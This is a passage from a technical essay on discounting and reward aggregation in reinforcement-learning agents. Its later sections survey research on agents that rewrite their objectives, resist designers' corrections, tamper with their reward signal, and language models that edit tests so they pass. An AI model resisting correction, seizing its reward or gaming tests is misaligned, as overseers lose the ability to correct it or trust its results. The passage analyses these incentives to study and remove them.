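He proposes multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent now carries out its plan. It needs to track only one extra number for each objective. Moghimi and colleagues used a similar adjustment to make hyperbolic discounting consistent.

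With this solution, the preferences no longer determine a combined discount factor. The designer could use the highest of the individual factors, or rescale the weights so they always add up to 1. The agent's best plan from the start is the same either way, because the weights compensate. The choice matters for comparing situations that follow different histories, and Pitis calls it a normative question and leaves it open. He also leaves open whether a designer should impose one discount factor on all objectives, which would remove the conflict.

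A consistent agent also keeps acting on its first-day preferences. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, which gradually moves the weights towards the current preferences. In his example, the agent's tastes change over the first ten steps until it values an occasional day of play. If it ignores earlier preferences, it plays for the first five steps, for a value of 2.635 by its first-day preferences. If it keeps 90% of the old weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which raises that value to 3.105. If it commits fully to its first-day preferences, the value is 3.200, but it works forever even though its tastes have changed.

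### How precise the preferences must be

To find γ, a designer has to identify a break-even gamble. In temporal γ-indifference, the delayed future has a probability of 1/(1+γ), which the table shows for several values of γ. For a delay of 100 steps, γ¹⁰⁰ replaces γ in the formula.

| Discount factor γ | Break-even probability, one-step delay | Break-even probability, 100-step delay |
|---|---|---|
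| 0.5 | 66.7% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 52.6% | 99.997% |
| 0.99 | 50.25% | 73.2% |
| 0.999 | 50.03% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

A discount factor of 0.99 favours the steady agent and 0.999 favours the explorer, but no designer could tell them apart by considering a delay of one step, where the probabilities differ by about a fifth of a percentage point. The difference is much clearer with a delay of 100 steps, although the designer then relies on the axioms to work out the discount factor for a single step.

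Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs both the reward function and the discount from a designer's answers. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps. The coin game has nine possible steps if the observation is the number of heads, but an agent that sees camera images has too many to list. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reduce the work by proving that, under additivity, a designer's preferences over gambles from one starting state determine the preferences from every state reachable from it. Even then, the designer may not have answers. Abel and colleagues note that earlier researchers found it hard to put a meaningful number on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

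Most real designers probably lack preferences complete enough to determine the discount factor γ exactly, but they may still recognise a wrong value. If a delivery robot takes one step a second and γ is 0.99, a delivery made 100 seconds later is worth only 37% as much. A designer who finds that absurd has a reason to raise γ or use longer steps, even without knowing which value would be right.

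## Placing the rule in the agent, the environment or a utility function

If the discount factor γ is a separate setting in the agent's program, a designer can easily raise it without changing the rewards, and anyone who reads the program can see how heavily the agent discounts. The aggregation rule can instead be part of the environment, which then supplies rewards that are already weighted, so the agent only has to add them up. Or the agent can have a utility function, which scores whole histories and may not use rewards at all.

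### An environment with a limited total reward

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, preferred not to leave the rule in the agent. They wanted a single measure of machine intelligence, and if the measure depends on γ, changing γ can reverse the ranking of two agents. They point out that discounting keeps the total reward finite and sets the weight of early reward relative to late reward. An environment can do both if its total reward can never exceed 1. Legg and Hutter call such environments reward-summable, and in them an agent's return is the sum of its rewards.

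A chess game that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else is reward-summable, and a win after 200 moves earns as much as a win after 20. The environment of the steady agent and the explorer is not, because two steps at 0.9 total more than 1. Its designer could make it reward-summable by multiplying the reward at step i by (1 − γ)γ^(i−1), because these weights sum to 1. As with ordinary discounting, the steady agent then collects more if γ is 0.99, and the explorer collects more if γ is 0.999. The designer's choice of γ therefore determines which agent does better, even though neither agent has a discount factor.

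Legg and Hutter's measure covers every computable environment that respects the limit, so it doesn't have to pick one of these versions. It gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. How much it favours patient agents therefore depends on which environments have short descriptions, which in turn depends on the programming language used to describe them. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that no standard language exists for this purpose and that the choice can significantly affect test results.

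The limit also excludes some tasks. If rewards can't be negative, the environment can't give the same reward for every good day of an unending task, since even a millionth of a point a day would exceed the limit after a million days. For a task like cooling a data centre, the environment has to give less and less reward for the same work.

Legg and Hutter require an environment's rewards to stay below a limit, which is natural for a game but, they admit, seems unreasonable if the environment is the whole universe. They reply that the universe itself contains no rewards for particular agents. Reward is an interpretation of what happens, like the pain a person feels on touching something hot. If reward were placed inside the agent, an agent with full control of it could simply give itself the maximum. The most accurate model would therefore have a separate goal system, which interprets the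 state of the environment and rewards the agent. The limit would then apply to the goal system, which Legg and Hutter treat as part of the environment for convenience.

This answers the doubt, but someone still has to build a goal system that respects the limit. Legg and Hutter suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to do this. The parameter they removed from the agent then becomes a setting of the goal system.

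When Legg and Veness turned the measure into a test, they used randomly generated programs as environments and could not tell whether a program would stay within the limit. They considered discounting, but it gives the least weight to the late steps, when an agent has probably learned the most. They settled on undiscounted totals over trials of a fixed length, which the tester has to choose.

### Rewards that arrive already discounted

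Bowling and colleagues have the designer who supplies the agent's rewards multiply each reward by all the earlier discount factors before sending it. The agent receives one number per step, as in the standard setup, and adds these numbers up. The designer could instead send the reward and the discount factor separately at every step and let the agent combine them.

Suppose the environment discounts rewards by a constant factor of 0.99 per step before the agent receives them. A success that the designer values at 1 gives a reward of 1 at the first step, 0.37 at step 101 and 0.00004 at step 1,001. An agent that accounts for this discounting makes the same choices as one that receives full rewards and discounts them itself, because all the remaining rewards have shrunk in the same proportion. A learning program that doesn't account for it may treat the shrinking rewards as evidence that its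 actions no longer work. The program may also apply its own discount factor. If that is also 0.99, the combined factor is 0.9801, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50.

In tasks with episodes, a discount factor of 0 marks the end of an episode. If the designer multiplies rewards by a running product of the discount factors, every reward from the second episode onwards is 0 unless the designer restarts the product for each episode. An agent that received the discount factors separately could restart the product itself.

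### How far a rule can move into the rewards

Any weighted sum can be built into the rewards this way, because multiplying each reward by its weight leaves a plain sum. The maximum requires Nägele and colleagues' conversion, which sets each new reward to the change in the return so far. A reward of 6 then becomes 6 if it comes first, 3 if it follows a 3, and 0 if it follows another 6. No fixed list of rewards could do this, even with a separate entry for every date.

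The table shows the payments under several rules and how much the designer has to remember to calculate them.

| Rule | Payments for rewards of 3, 6 and 2 | What the designer has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 3, 5.4, 1.62 | The current weight |
| Maximum | 3, 3, 0 | The highest reward so far |
| Minimum | 3, 0, −1 | The lowest reward so far |
| Mean | 3, 1.5, −0.83 | The number of rewards and their total |
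| Median | 3, 1.5, −1.5 | Every reward so far |

Bowling and colleagues point out that converting a general utility function into rewards can require remembering the entire history, so an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute them.

Storing the history may be a smaller problem than learning from it. In the coin game, which has nine possible steps, a record of 20 rounds fits into 64 bits. But there are 9²⁰ such records, or about 12 billion billion. An agent that learned a separate estimate for each would almost never see the same record twice. If the payments depend only on the highest reward so far, the agent needs to distinguish only two cases, because every reward in the game is $0 or $1.

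### Scoring whole histories

A designer who uses a utility function over whole histories doesn't need to convert anything into rewards. The function can score a history by something other than reward, such as whether a patient recovered. Heinisch notes in *Universal agents and utility functions* that rewards are a special case, since a utility function can add up the rewards in a history.

Heinisch calls specifying a utility function strictly harder than specifying rewards, because the designer has to know the function ahead of time. In Heinisch's example of a reward system, a man called Bob rewards the agent by pushing a button. Bob can see what the agent does before deciding whether it deserves a reward, but a utility function must already cover histories that nobody has thought of. Heinisch still considers a utility function safer, because a clever agent could trick or threaten Bob into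 pushing the button.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, Hutter's idealised reward maximiser, to general utility functions. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It updates these weights as its history grows and chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is a theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power.

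Wyeth and Hutter show that this agent has an optimal policy if its utility function is continuous, meaning two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Hutter's waiting example fails this condition. An agent that waits forever and one that acts at step 1,000,000 have identical histories until then, but the first gets 0 and the second gets almost 1. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, while the long-run average and the undiscounted maximum are not.

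A continuous utility function brings back a kind of horizon. AIXI has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, so for any amount, however small, there is a step after which nothing can change the utility by more than that amount. The designer can choose almost any preferences over histories but still has to decide how quickly the future stops mattering.

### What an ending is worth

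Some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing output, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. As a result, the probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. The standard formula for discounted reward treats the missing probability as the chance that no more reward will arrive. A general utility function has no such default, so the designer must decide what the missing probability means.

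When an agent's probabilities for what comes next add up to less than 1, the missing probability could be the chance that the interaction ends, which researchers usually call the agent's death. The designer then has to assign a utility to every history that stops. The missing probability could also mean that some of the agent's hypotheses make no prediction about what comes next. In that case, the agent could rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, or assume the worst possible continuation. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

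In one of their examples, the agent can take a safe action for a reward of 1 or a risky action for a reward of 2, but the risky action has a 50% chance of ending the run before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ. Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the agent always takes the risky action, the first reward has a weight of 1/2 and arrives half the time, so it contributes 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. Each later reward contributes a quarter as much as the one before, for a total of 2/3.

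The safe policy wins if an ended run earns nothing more. Under other interpretations, the same formulas can favour the risky one.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always risky | Always safe |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends and earns nothing more | 2/3 | 1 |
| Worst continuation, if a reward of 0 is possible | 2/3 | 1 |
| Worst continuation, if the lowest possible reward is 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Rescaled probabilities | 2 | 1 |

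Even a pessimistic agent takes the risk if the worst future it considers possible gives a reward of 1 per step. Wyeth and Hutter find that assuming the worst can make the agent's expected utility easier to approximate by computer, but they concede that ignorance about what comes next doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

### Adding a constant to every reward

If every run has the same length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect which policy is best, because every return changes by the same amount. If the agent's actions affect how long a run lasts, the constant is added more times in longer runs, which can change which policy is best. The table shows the effect in Wyeth and Hutter's example, assuming the agent receives no reward after a run ends.

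| Change to every reward | Always risky | Always safe | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 1 | Safe |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Subtract 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.4 | Risky |
| Subtract 3 | −0.33 | −2 | Risky |

The best policy changes while both rewards are still positive. After the designer subtracts 3, both are negative. An action that ended the run at once would then be better than either policy, because its return would be 0.

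Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that for an agent that maximises expected reward, such an ending is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. They then prove two results for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to end the run immediately, as long as another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Moving the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

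A similar reversal can happen in ordinary tasks. Suppose a designer gives a robot a reward of −1 at every step to make it leave a room quickly. The exit is 20 steps away, and a stairwell, where a fall would end the run, is 2 steps away. The robot's total reward is −20 if it walks to the exit and −2 if it falls down the stairs, so it gets more reward by falling unless reaching the exit earns a bonus of more than 18. If the designer instead gives +1 at every step and no bonus, the robot gets the most reward by staying in the room forever.

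This sensitivity affects totals and discounted sums, but not the mean, maximum or minimum reward of a run. Adding a constant to every reward raises each of those three by that constant, however long the run lasts.

Martin and colleagues suggest that the range of rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards might shut itself down once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to shut down would be a significant design challenge.

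An agent that must learn about its environment may also come to underestimate the chance of an ending, because it never observes one. Suppose it starts out thinking that the risk of an ending at each step is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. After it survives 20 steps, its estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 5% to about 1.1%, even if the true risk is 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate approaches zero for the actions it takes, although it may still expect to die from actions it has never tried. Once an agent no longer expects an ending, the value its designer assigns to one has little influence on what it does.

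A designer can stop an added constant from changing which policy is best by including an explicit "ended" state whose reward shifts along with the others. If 3 is also subtracted from the ended state's reward at each step in Wyeth and Hutter's example, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −2.33, so the safe policy is better, as it was before the change. But the designer first has to choose the ended state's reward, which need not be 0. Moving the rule out of the agent's settings therefore leaves the choice to whoever writes the rewards or the utility function, and other people may find it harder to notice and change there.

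## Whether a rational agent keeps the objective it was given

A designer can write the rewards, the aggregation rule and the treatment of chance into an agent's program. If the agent can edit that program, it could replace this objective with a different one. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently capable agents would usually protect their objectives, though he also discussed some exceptions.

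Omohundro's main example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. He says the robot would resist an attempt to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Suppose the robot has time for 1,000 more games and wins half of whatever it plays. With its present goal, it expects 500 chess wins. If it divided its time equally between the two games, it would expect 250 wins at each, but its present goal gives no value to winning at checkers. Judged by that goal, the change would be a loss of 250 wins.

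### The argument for goal preservation

The general argument needs four premises:

1. The agent compares actions by their expected consequences, which it scores by its present objective.
2. It can predict how a change to its objective would affect its later actions.
3. If it leaves its objective alone, its later actions will be the best available by its present objective.
4. The stored objective affects the world only through the agent's actions.

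By the third premise, changing the objective can't lead to better actions later, and by the fourth, it can't help in any other way. The agent therefore never gains by changing its objective. As Omohundro (2009) puts it in *AGI-08 Talk*, "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". The agent loses if the change would make it act worse by its present standards.

The talk also lists three exceptions in which the fourth premise fails. An agent might have a utility function that refers to itself, for example one that counts how long its stored utility function has the value zero. The function might take up so much storage that the agent would rather delete the parts it doesn't expect to use. Or the agent might add a desire for revenge and show this to a potential attacker to deter them. Omohundro considers the first two unlikely in practice.

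Threats can have a similar effect. Suppose the chess robot's owner will switch it off unless it accepts checkers as a goal. The robot expects 250 chess wins if it accepts and none if it refuses, so it accepts. Omohundro mentions a system so short of money that it takes payment to add a marketer's products to its goals, and defeated military systems that accept modified goals to avoid destruction.

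Omohundro also expects self-improving agents to make their goals explicit, because a goal that is only implicit in a complicated algorithm might be lost the next time the agent modifies itself. If an agent's aggregation rule is the default setting of a software library, the agent would have to identify the rule before it could protect it.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a mathematical model. Each action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. At every step, the utility function gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of these scores. For an ordinary reward maximiser, the score is the latest reward.

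The model allows any modification at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but a proof that an agent makes no harmful changes under these conditions also covers agents with fewer options. The model also assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions depend on past modifications, which serves as the fourth premise.

Everitt and colleagues compare three agents. The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that time. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility functions, but only the realistic agent takes account of how modifications would change its later actions.

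In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. It types in moves and receives a reward that depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. A bug in the interface also lets it type a command that sets its utility function to 1, whatever happens. Suppose γ is 0.99 and normal play earns an expected 0.01 per step. Suppose also that an agent with the new utility function never wins again, because every move is equally good to it.

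| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of setting its utility to 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 | 100 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Realistic | 1 | 0.01 | Plays on |

The hedonistic agent counts a score of 1 at every future step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing as before, so it values the two options equally. The realistic agent predicts that its later self would stop trying to win, so it counts only the 0.01 from the move it makes at the same time as the change.

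Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent:

- For the hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that equals 1 is an optimal policy in every situation. No policy can do better, because 1 is the highest possible score at each step. The result still holds if the agent foresees how its later actions will change.
- For the ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in one self-modification have the same value. An optimal policy may therefore include a harmful modification, such as damage to the agent's own circuits.
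- If the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then every policy it later adopts also chooses optimal actions by its first utility function.

The proof for the realistic agent proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a new policy that would act worse after some possible observation. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so the new policy has a strictly lower expected value than the original, and the agent doesn't choose it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version. It can also adopt a policy that would act badly in situations that its actions will never bring about.

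The hedonistic agent violates the first of the four premises because it scores the future by a later objective, and the ignorant agent violates the second. Intelligence alone therefore does not make an agent preserve its goals. The agent also has to evaluate its future in the right way. Everitt and colleagues warn that their result for hedonistic agents applies to agents that maximise a score at every step, as in reinforcement learning.

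A realistic agent also protects an objective that its designer got wrong. Suppose an agent with γ at 0.99 can behave like either the steady agent or the explorer, and its designer decides that γ should have been 0.999. The change would turn it from a steady agent into an explorer, which would lower its return from 90 to 55.8 when judged with γ at 0.99, so it has a reason to resist. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that learns its goal by updating its utility function may want to stop learning, and that an agent may turn itself into one that doesn't explore if exploring lowers its expected utility.

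### When an agent gains by rewriting its time weights

The agent in this model can rewrite its utility function, but the discount factor γ is constant. Constant discounting is time-consistent, so the model leaves out agents whose weights on future rewards shift as time passes. Such an agent can satisfy the first, second and fourth premises and still have a reason to rewrite itself. The third premise fails for it because its objective changes even if it leaves its program alone.

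In Lattimore and Hutter's example with three paths, the path with rewards of 1, 1 and 3 is best by the agent's step 1 weights, with a value of 9. But an agent that foresees it would leave this path at step 2 takes the immediate reward of 4 instead, for a value of 8.

Now suppose the agent can rewrite its step 2 weights for the second and third rewards, and it replaces 3 and 1 with its step 1 weights, 1 and 2. At step 2, staying on the path will then be worth 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 and leaving it will be worth 1 × 3 = 3, so the agent will stay. By the step 1 weights, the rewrite raises the value from 8 to 9.

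The proof for the realistic agent does not cover this case, because it compares each altered successor with an unaltered one and assumes, wrongly here, that the unaltered one still acts optimally by the first objective.

If the act of rewriting doesn't itself reduce reward, an agent never does worse by its present weights when it imposes them on its later selves, because they will then carry out the plan that is best by those weights. The agent gains nothing if its rule is already time-consistent, or if its later selves would have no reason to depart from the plan in its environment. An agent that doesn't foresee that its weights will change also sees no gain, because it expects to follow the plan anyway.

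Other agents can add to the pressure on an agent to rewrite its objective. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would try to remove any irrationality that others could exploit, such as preferring Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. Hyperbolic discounting creates a similar weakness. Suppose an agent with κ at 1 is due to receive $100 on day 30. On day 0 it would pay up to 21 cents to receive $110 on day 31 instead. On day 30 it would pay up to $45 to switch back. A trader who charged 20 cents for the first exchange and $40 for the second would leave the agent with its original $100 but $40.20 in charges.

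Once the agent has imposed its present weights, each weight is tied to a fixed date, so the new rule is time-consistent. The third premise now holds, and the agent has a reason to protect its new weights. But those weights depend on when the agent first became able to edit them.

Suppose two copies of the hyperbolic agent will choose on day 35 between $100 that day and $110 on day 36. The first copy can edit its weights from day 0, and the second from day 30.

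| When the agent fixes its weights | Value of $100 on day 35 | Value of $110 on day 36 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/36 = 2.78 | 110/37 = 2.97 | $110 |
| Day 30 | 100/6 = 16.67 | 110/7 = 15.71 | $100 |

The two copies start with the same program but end up with different permanent objectives. A designer who chose an inconsistent rule might not know when the agent will learn to edit itself, and so could not predict which objective it will keep.

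The agent that postpones forever has a fixed lookahead and counts only the present reward and the next one. If it imposes these weights at step 1, it takes the reward of 2/3 at step 2 instead of getting nothing. But the imposed weights are zero from step 3 onwards, so the agent then has nothing to pursue. At step 1 it has no reason to prevent this, because it gives no weight to anything after step 2.

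### Seizing the reward signal

An agent can keep its objective and still interfere with what the objective measures. The realistic chess agent would not set its utility function to 1. But if its utility were the latest reward and it found a way to make the chess program send a reward of 1 at every step, it would expect a return of 100 under its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues state that their theorem does not rule this out.

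Omohundro makes the same distinction with a chess robot that stores its number of wins in memory. If its goal is to maximize that stored number, it can increase the number without playing. He says the problem goes away if the goal refers to what should happen in the world. A designer must then describe winning at chess without relying on any signal the robot can alter, and it is harder to give such a description for a goal like helping a patient.

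Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that calculates an agent's reward, from tampering with the information that program receives. In some versions of Super Mario, a particular sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code, which an agent could use to set its score directly. A self-driving car could instead exploit a fault in its GPS receiver so that it seems to have arrived. Its reward function would still work as intended but would receive false information.

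The argument that an agent would tamper with its reward assumes that the agent chooses its actions for the reward it will receive, that it can influence the process that produces the reward, and that tampering would bring more reward than doing the task.

Each premise can fail. Tampering brings no extra reward if the reward function already gives the maximum everywhere. Tampering with observations may also deprive the agent of information it needs to act. Designers can try to isolate or encrypt the reward process, although Everitt and colleagues doubt that this would stop a sufficiently capable agent. Finally, an agent trained with reward might not be trying to get reward. This objection applies to this whole part of the argument.

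In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of which quantities can influence which others. If no chain of influence runs from the agent's action through the reward function to its reward, the diagram proves that the agent has no incentive to tamper with the function. If there is such a chain, the agent may have an incentive, but the diagram doesn't prove that it does.

### Removing the incentive to tamper

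Everitt and colleagues illustrate their remedies with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designer wants a reward of 1 for each diamond in a goal area and −1 for each rock, but the program starts with these values reversed. If the agent visits a square where the user stands, the user corrects the values. On two other squares, the agent can change the values itself.

A standard reward maximiser sets both values to 1 and collects everything. The first remedy is to make the agent score future situations by its present reward function, even if it expects that function to change. In one version, the agent takes into account that a changed function would change its later actions, as the realistic agent does. In the other, it plans as if its present function would also determine all its later actions.

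The table shows the reward per step at the end, assuming the grid contains one diamond and two rocks and the agent can move all three.

| Agent | What it does | Reward received | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | Sets both values to 1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses present function, foresees changed actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
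| Uses present function, ignores changed actions | Accepts the correction and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that foresees how its actions would change does worst by the designer's standard, because it protects the mistaken reward function from correction. The agent that ignores those changes has no reason to avoid the user or to seek a change, so the user can correct it. The ignorant agent of the 2016 paper reasons in a similar way, but its indifference was a defect because it could damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues say the better choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

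The learning algorithm may also determine the choice. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm, may take them into account.

A designer who wants to be able to correct the aggregation rule must also choose whether the agent takes into account how a new rule would change its actions. An agent that does has a reason to protect a time-consistent rule, even a mistaken one, and to replace an inconsistent one. An agent that doesn't has no reason to do either, so its designer can still correct the rule, but an accident can also change it.

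These results rest on assumptions that resemble the fourth premise. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world, not the agent's later reward function. For the agent that foresees its changes, a third assumption is that the function carries no information about what will happen next.

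A second remedy is to make the agent learn the intended reward function in a way it can't influence. One version treats the user's preferences as an unknown fact and what the user says or does as evidence about it. Changing the evidence would not change the fact, so the agent's only incentive is to make the evidence more informative. That incentive is mostly useful, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user. The designer also has to specify how the evidence relates to the preferences, and if the designer gets this wrong, the agent may ignore valid corrections.

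In another version, the agent works out which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximises that function. In the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would have corrected the values, so it collects diamonds. But if the user makes a correction that they would not have made under the safe policy, the agent may ignore it.

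Tampering with observations needs different remedies. In a second grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, as if by taping pictures to its camera lens. A reward function that depends on the entire history could reward only the exact moves that lead to the real diamond. This works in principle whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but a designer who knew that policy could program it directly.

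A more practical idea is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that predicts its future observations well has a reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are, because it could later remove the fake ones and see clearly again. But the reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. If the agent represents 90% confidence in one state and 10% in another as (0.9, 0.1), and later lists the states in reverse order, the same reward function would reward the opposite behaviour.

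Everitt and colleagues conclude that combining these remedies can remove the incentive to tamper under reasonable assumptions. They leave it to later work to turn the remedies into practical algorithms and test them. The remedies also don't help a designer find a good reward function.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

All these results concern agents that choose actions by calculating which ones score best under their objective. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that agents produced by training usually don't work this way. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He thinks training with reward will not generally produce reward optimisers.

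In his example, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The argument has four steps:

1. Each press strengthens whatever processing in the agent led to the action.
2. Early in training, that processing concerns trash and cans, not the button.
3. By the time the agent understands what the button does, it already cares about putting trash away.
4. It can predict that pressing the button itself would turn it into an agent that presses buttons instead of putting trash away, so it doesn't press it.

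The last step applies the argument for goal preservation to a goal the agent acquired in training. Omohundro's reasoning is therefore reassuring if the agent came to want clean rooms, since it would have a reason not to become a reward seeker. But an agent that came to want reward would protect that goal too, which is a worry.

One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim for it.

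Another reply is based on theorems that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return, even if that policy is to seize the reward signal. Turner thinks these theorems don't apply to realistic agents because they require the agent to try everything, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. He recommends keeping the button away from an agent that might press it by accident early on, until the agent can understand the consequences.

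Turner accepts that AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, would take control of its reward signal, but he doesn't think real training leads to anything like AIXI. He also accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, and expects intelligent trained agents to have some weaker desire for it. In a note added in 2023, he limited the post's claims to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment, such as PPO.

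The CoinRun agents kept running to the end of the level after the researchers moved the coin. This seems to support his view, but an agent that wanted reward and mistakenly believed it came from the end of the level would have done the same. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to let the agent know where the reward now is and see whether it changes course.

Reward hacking in language models raises the same difficulty. Suppose a model is asked to write a working program, and training rewards it when the program passes a set of tests. If the model edits the tests so that they always pass, it isn't pursuing what its designers wanted. It might be pursuing reward, or it might have learned to make tests pass whether or not anyone rewards it. To find out which, the designers could convincingly tell the model that nobody will score this run. The model would then still have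 a reason to edit the tests if its goal were to make them pass, but not if its goal were reward.

Turner's second step is also less secure for language models than for the trash-collecting agent. He acknowledges that training on a broad range of tasks could strengthen a concern for reward. Thinking about what earns reward helps with both solving mazes and writing sonnets, while skill at either task helps only with that task. He also says that he has not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. The pretraining text includes a great deal about tests, grades and scores, so such a model may recognise that it is being scored before it receives its first reward. His argument is therefore most convincing for an agent that learns a single task from scratch.

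If Turner is right about a given system, its discount factor is not an objective that it could keep or discard. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps after an action has 37% of the weight of an immediate one in determining how much training strengthens that action. The resulting agent might still want a clean room next year as much as a clean room today. Its designers would have to test its behaviour to find out how far ahead it plans, because they could not infer this from the value of γ used in training.

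## Learning reward from people under the wrong rule

Designers often can't write down a reward function for what they want, so they infer one from people's choices. A common method is to show someone two short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better. Someone who prefers a clip of a chess agent capturing a queen may value the capture itself or expect it to lead to a win. To infer reward from this choice, the designer has to make an assumption about how the person combined what happened in the clip with what they expected to happen next.

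### Three models of the same choice

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three ways in which a person might score a clip:

- **Partial return** is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Designers commonly assume this model.
- **Bootstrapped return** is that sum plus the reward the person expects after the clip ends.
- **Cumulative advantage**, which Knox and colleagues proposed, compares each action with the best one available and adds up the results. The best action scores 0, and any other action scores minus the expected return it gives up.

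Suppose a robot stands in the second of seven cells in a corridor. Its owner wants it to reach a treasure in the seventh cell. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, and each step subtracts 1. One clip shows the robot stepping left, and the other shows it stepping right. The owner wrongly believes that a robot leaving the corridor at the left end reappears at the right end. This mistake is borrowed from an example by Marklund and Van Roy. The owner therefore thinks the robot is one step from the treasure after stepping left and three steps from it after stepping right.

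| Score | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 |
| Bootstrapped return | −1 + 9 = 8 | −1 + 7 = 6 |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 | −2 |

The owner prefers the step to the left by a margin of 2. The agent knows the corridor is closed at both ends. What it infers from this preference depends on the model it assumes.

| Model the agent assumes | What the choice implies |
|---|---|
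| Partial return | A step left earns 2 more than a step right |
| Cumulative advantage | Something valuable is at the left end, such as a second treasure worth at least 8 |
| Bootstrapped return | The owner may simply expect 2 more reward after the step left |

Under bootstrapped return, the agent can't separate reward from expected future return using one of the owner's choices, but it can with more choices. Suppose one clip shows left then right and the other shows right then left. Both end in the second cell, so the expected future return cancels out. The owner is indifferent between the clips, so the agent can infer that the steps carry the same penalty.

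### Which models recover the reward

Marklund and Van Roy call a learned reward aligned if it ranks possible futures as the person does. The table shows when unlimited data would produce an aligned reward. In the middle row, the agent knows how the environment works.

| How people choose | Agent assumes partial return | Agent assumes cumulative advantage | Agent assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
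| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if people's beliefs are correct | Only if people's beliefs are correct | Only if people's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Assuming bootstrapped return works at least as well as either alternative in every row. It works even for people who choose by partial return, because the agent can learn that their expected future reward is zero everywhere. No model works when people choose by cumulative advantage and their beliefs are wrong. In the corridor, the agent would learn that moving left is ideal even in the leftmost cell, so it would push against the wall.

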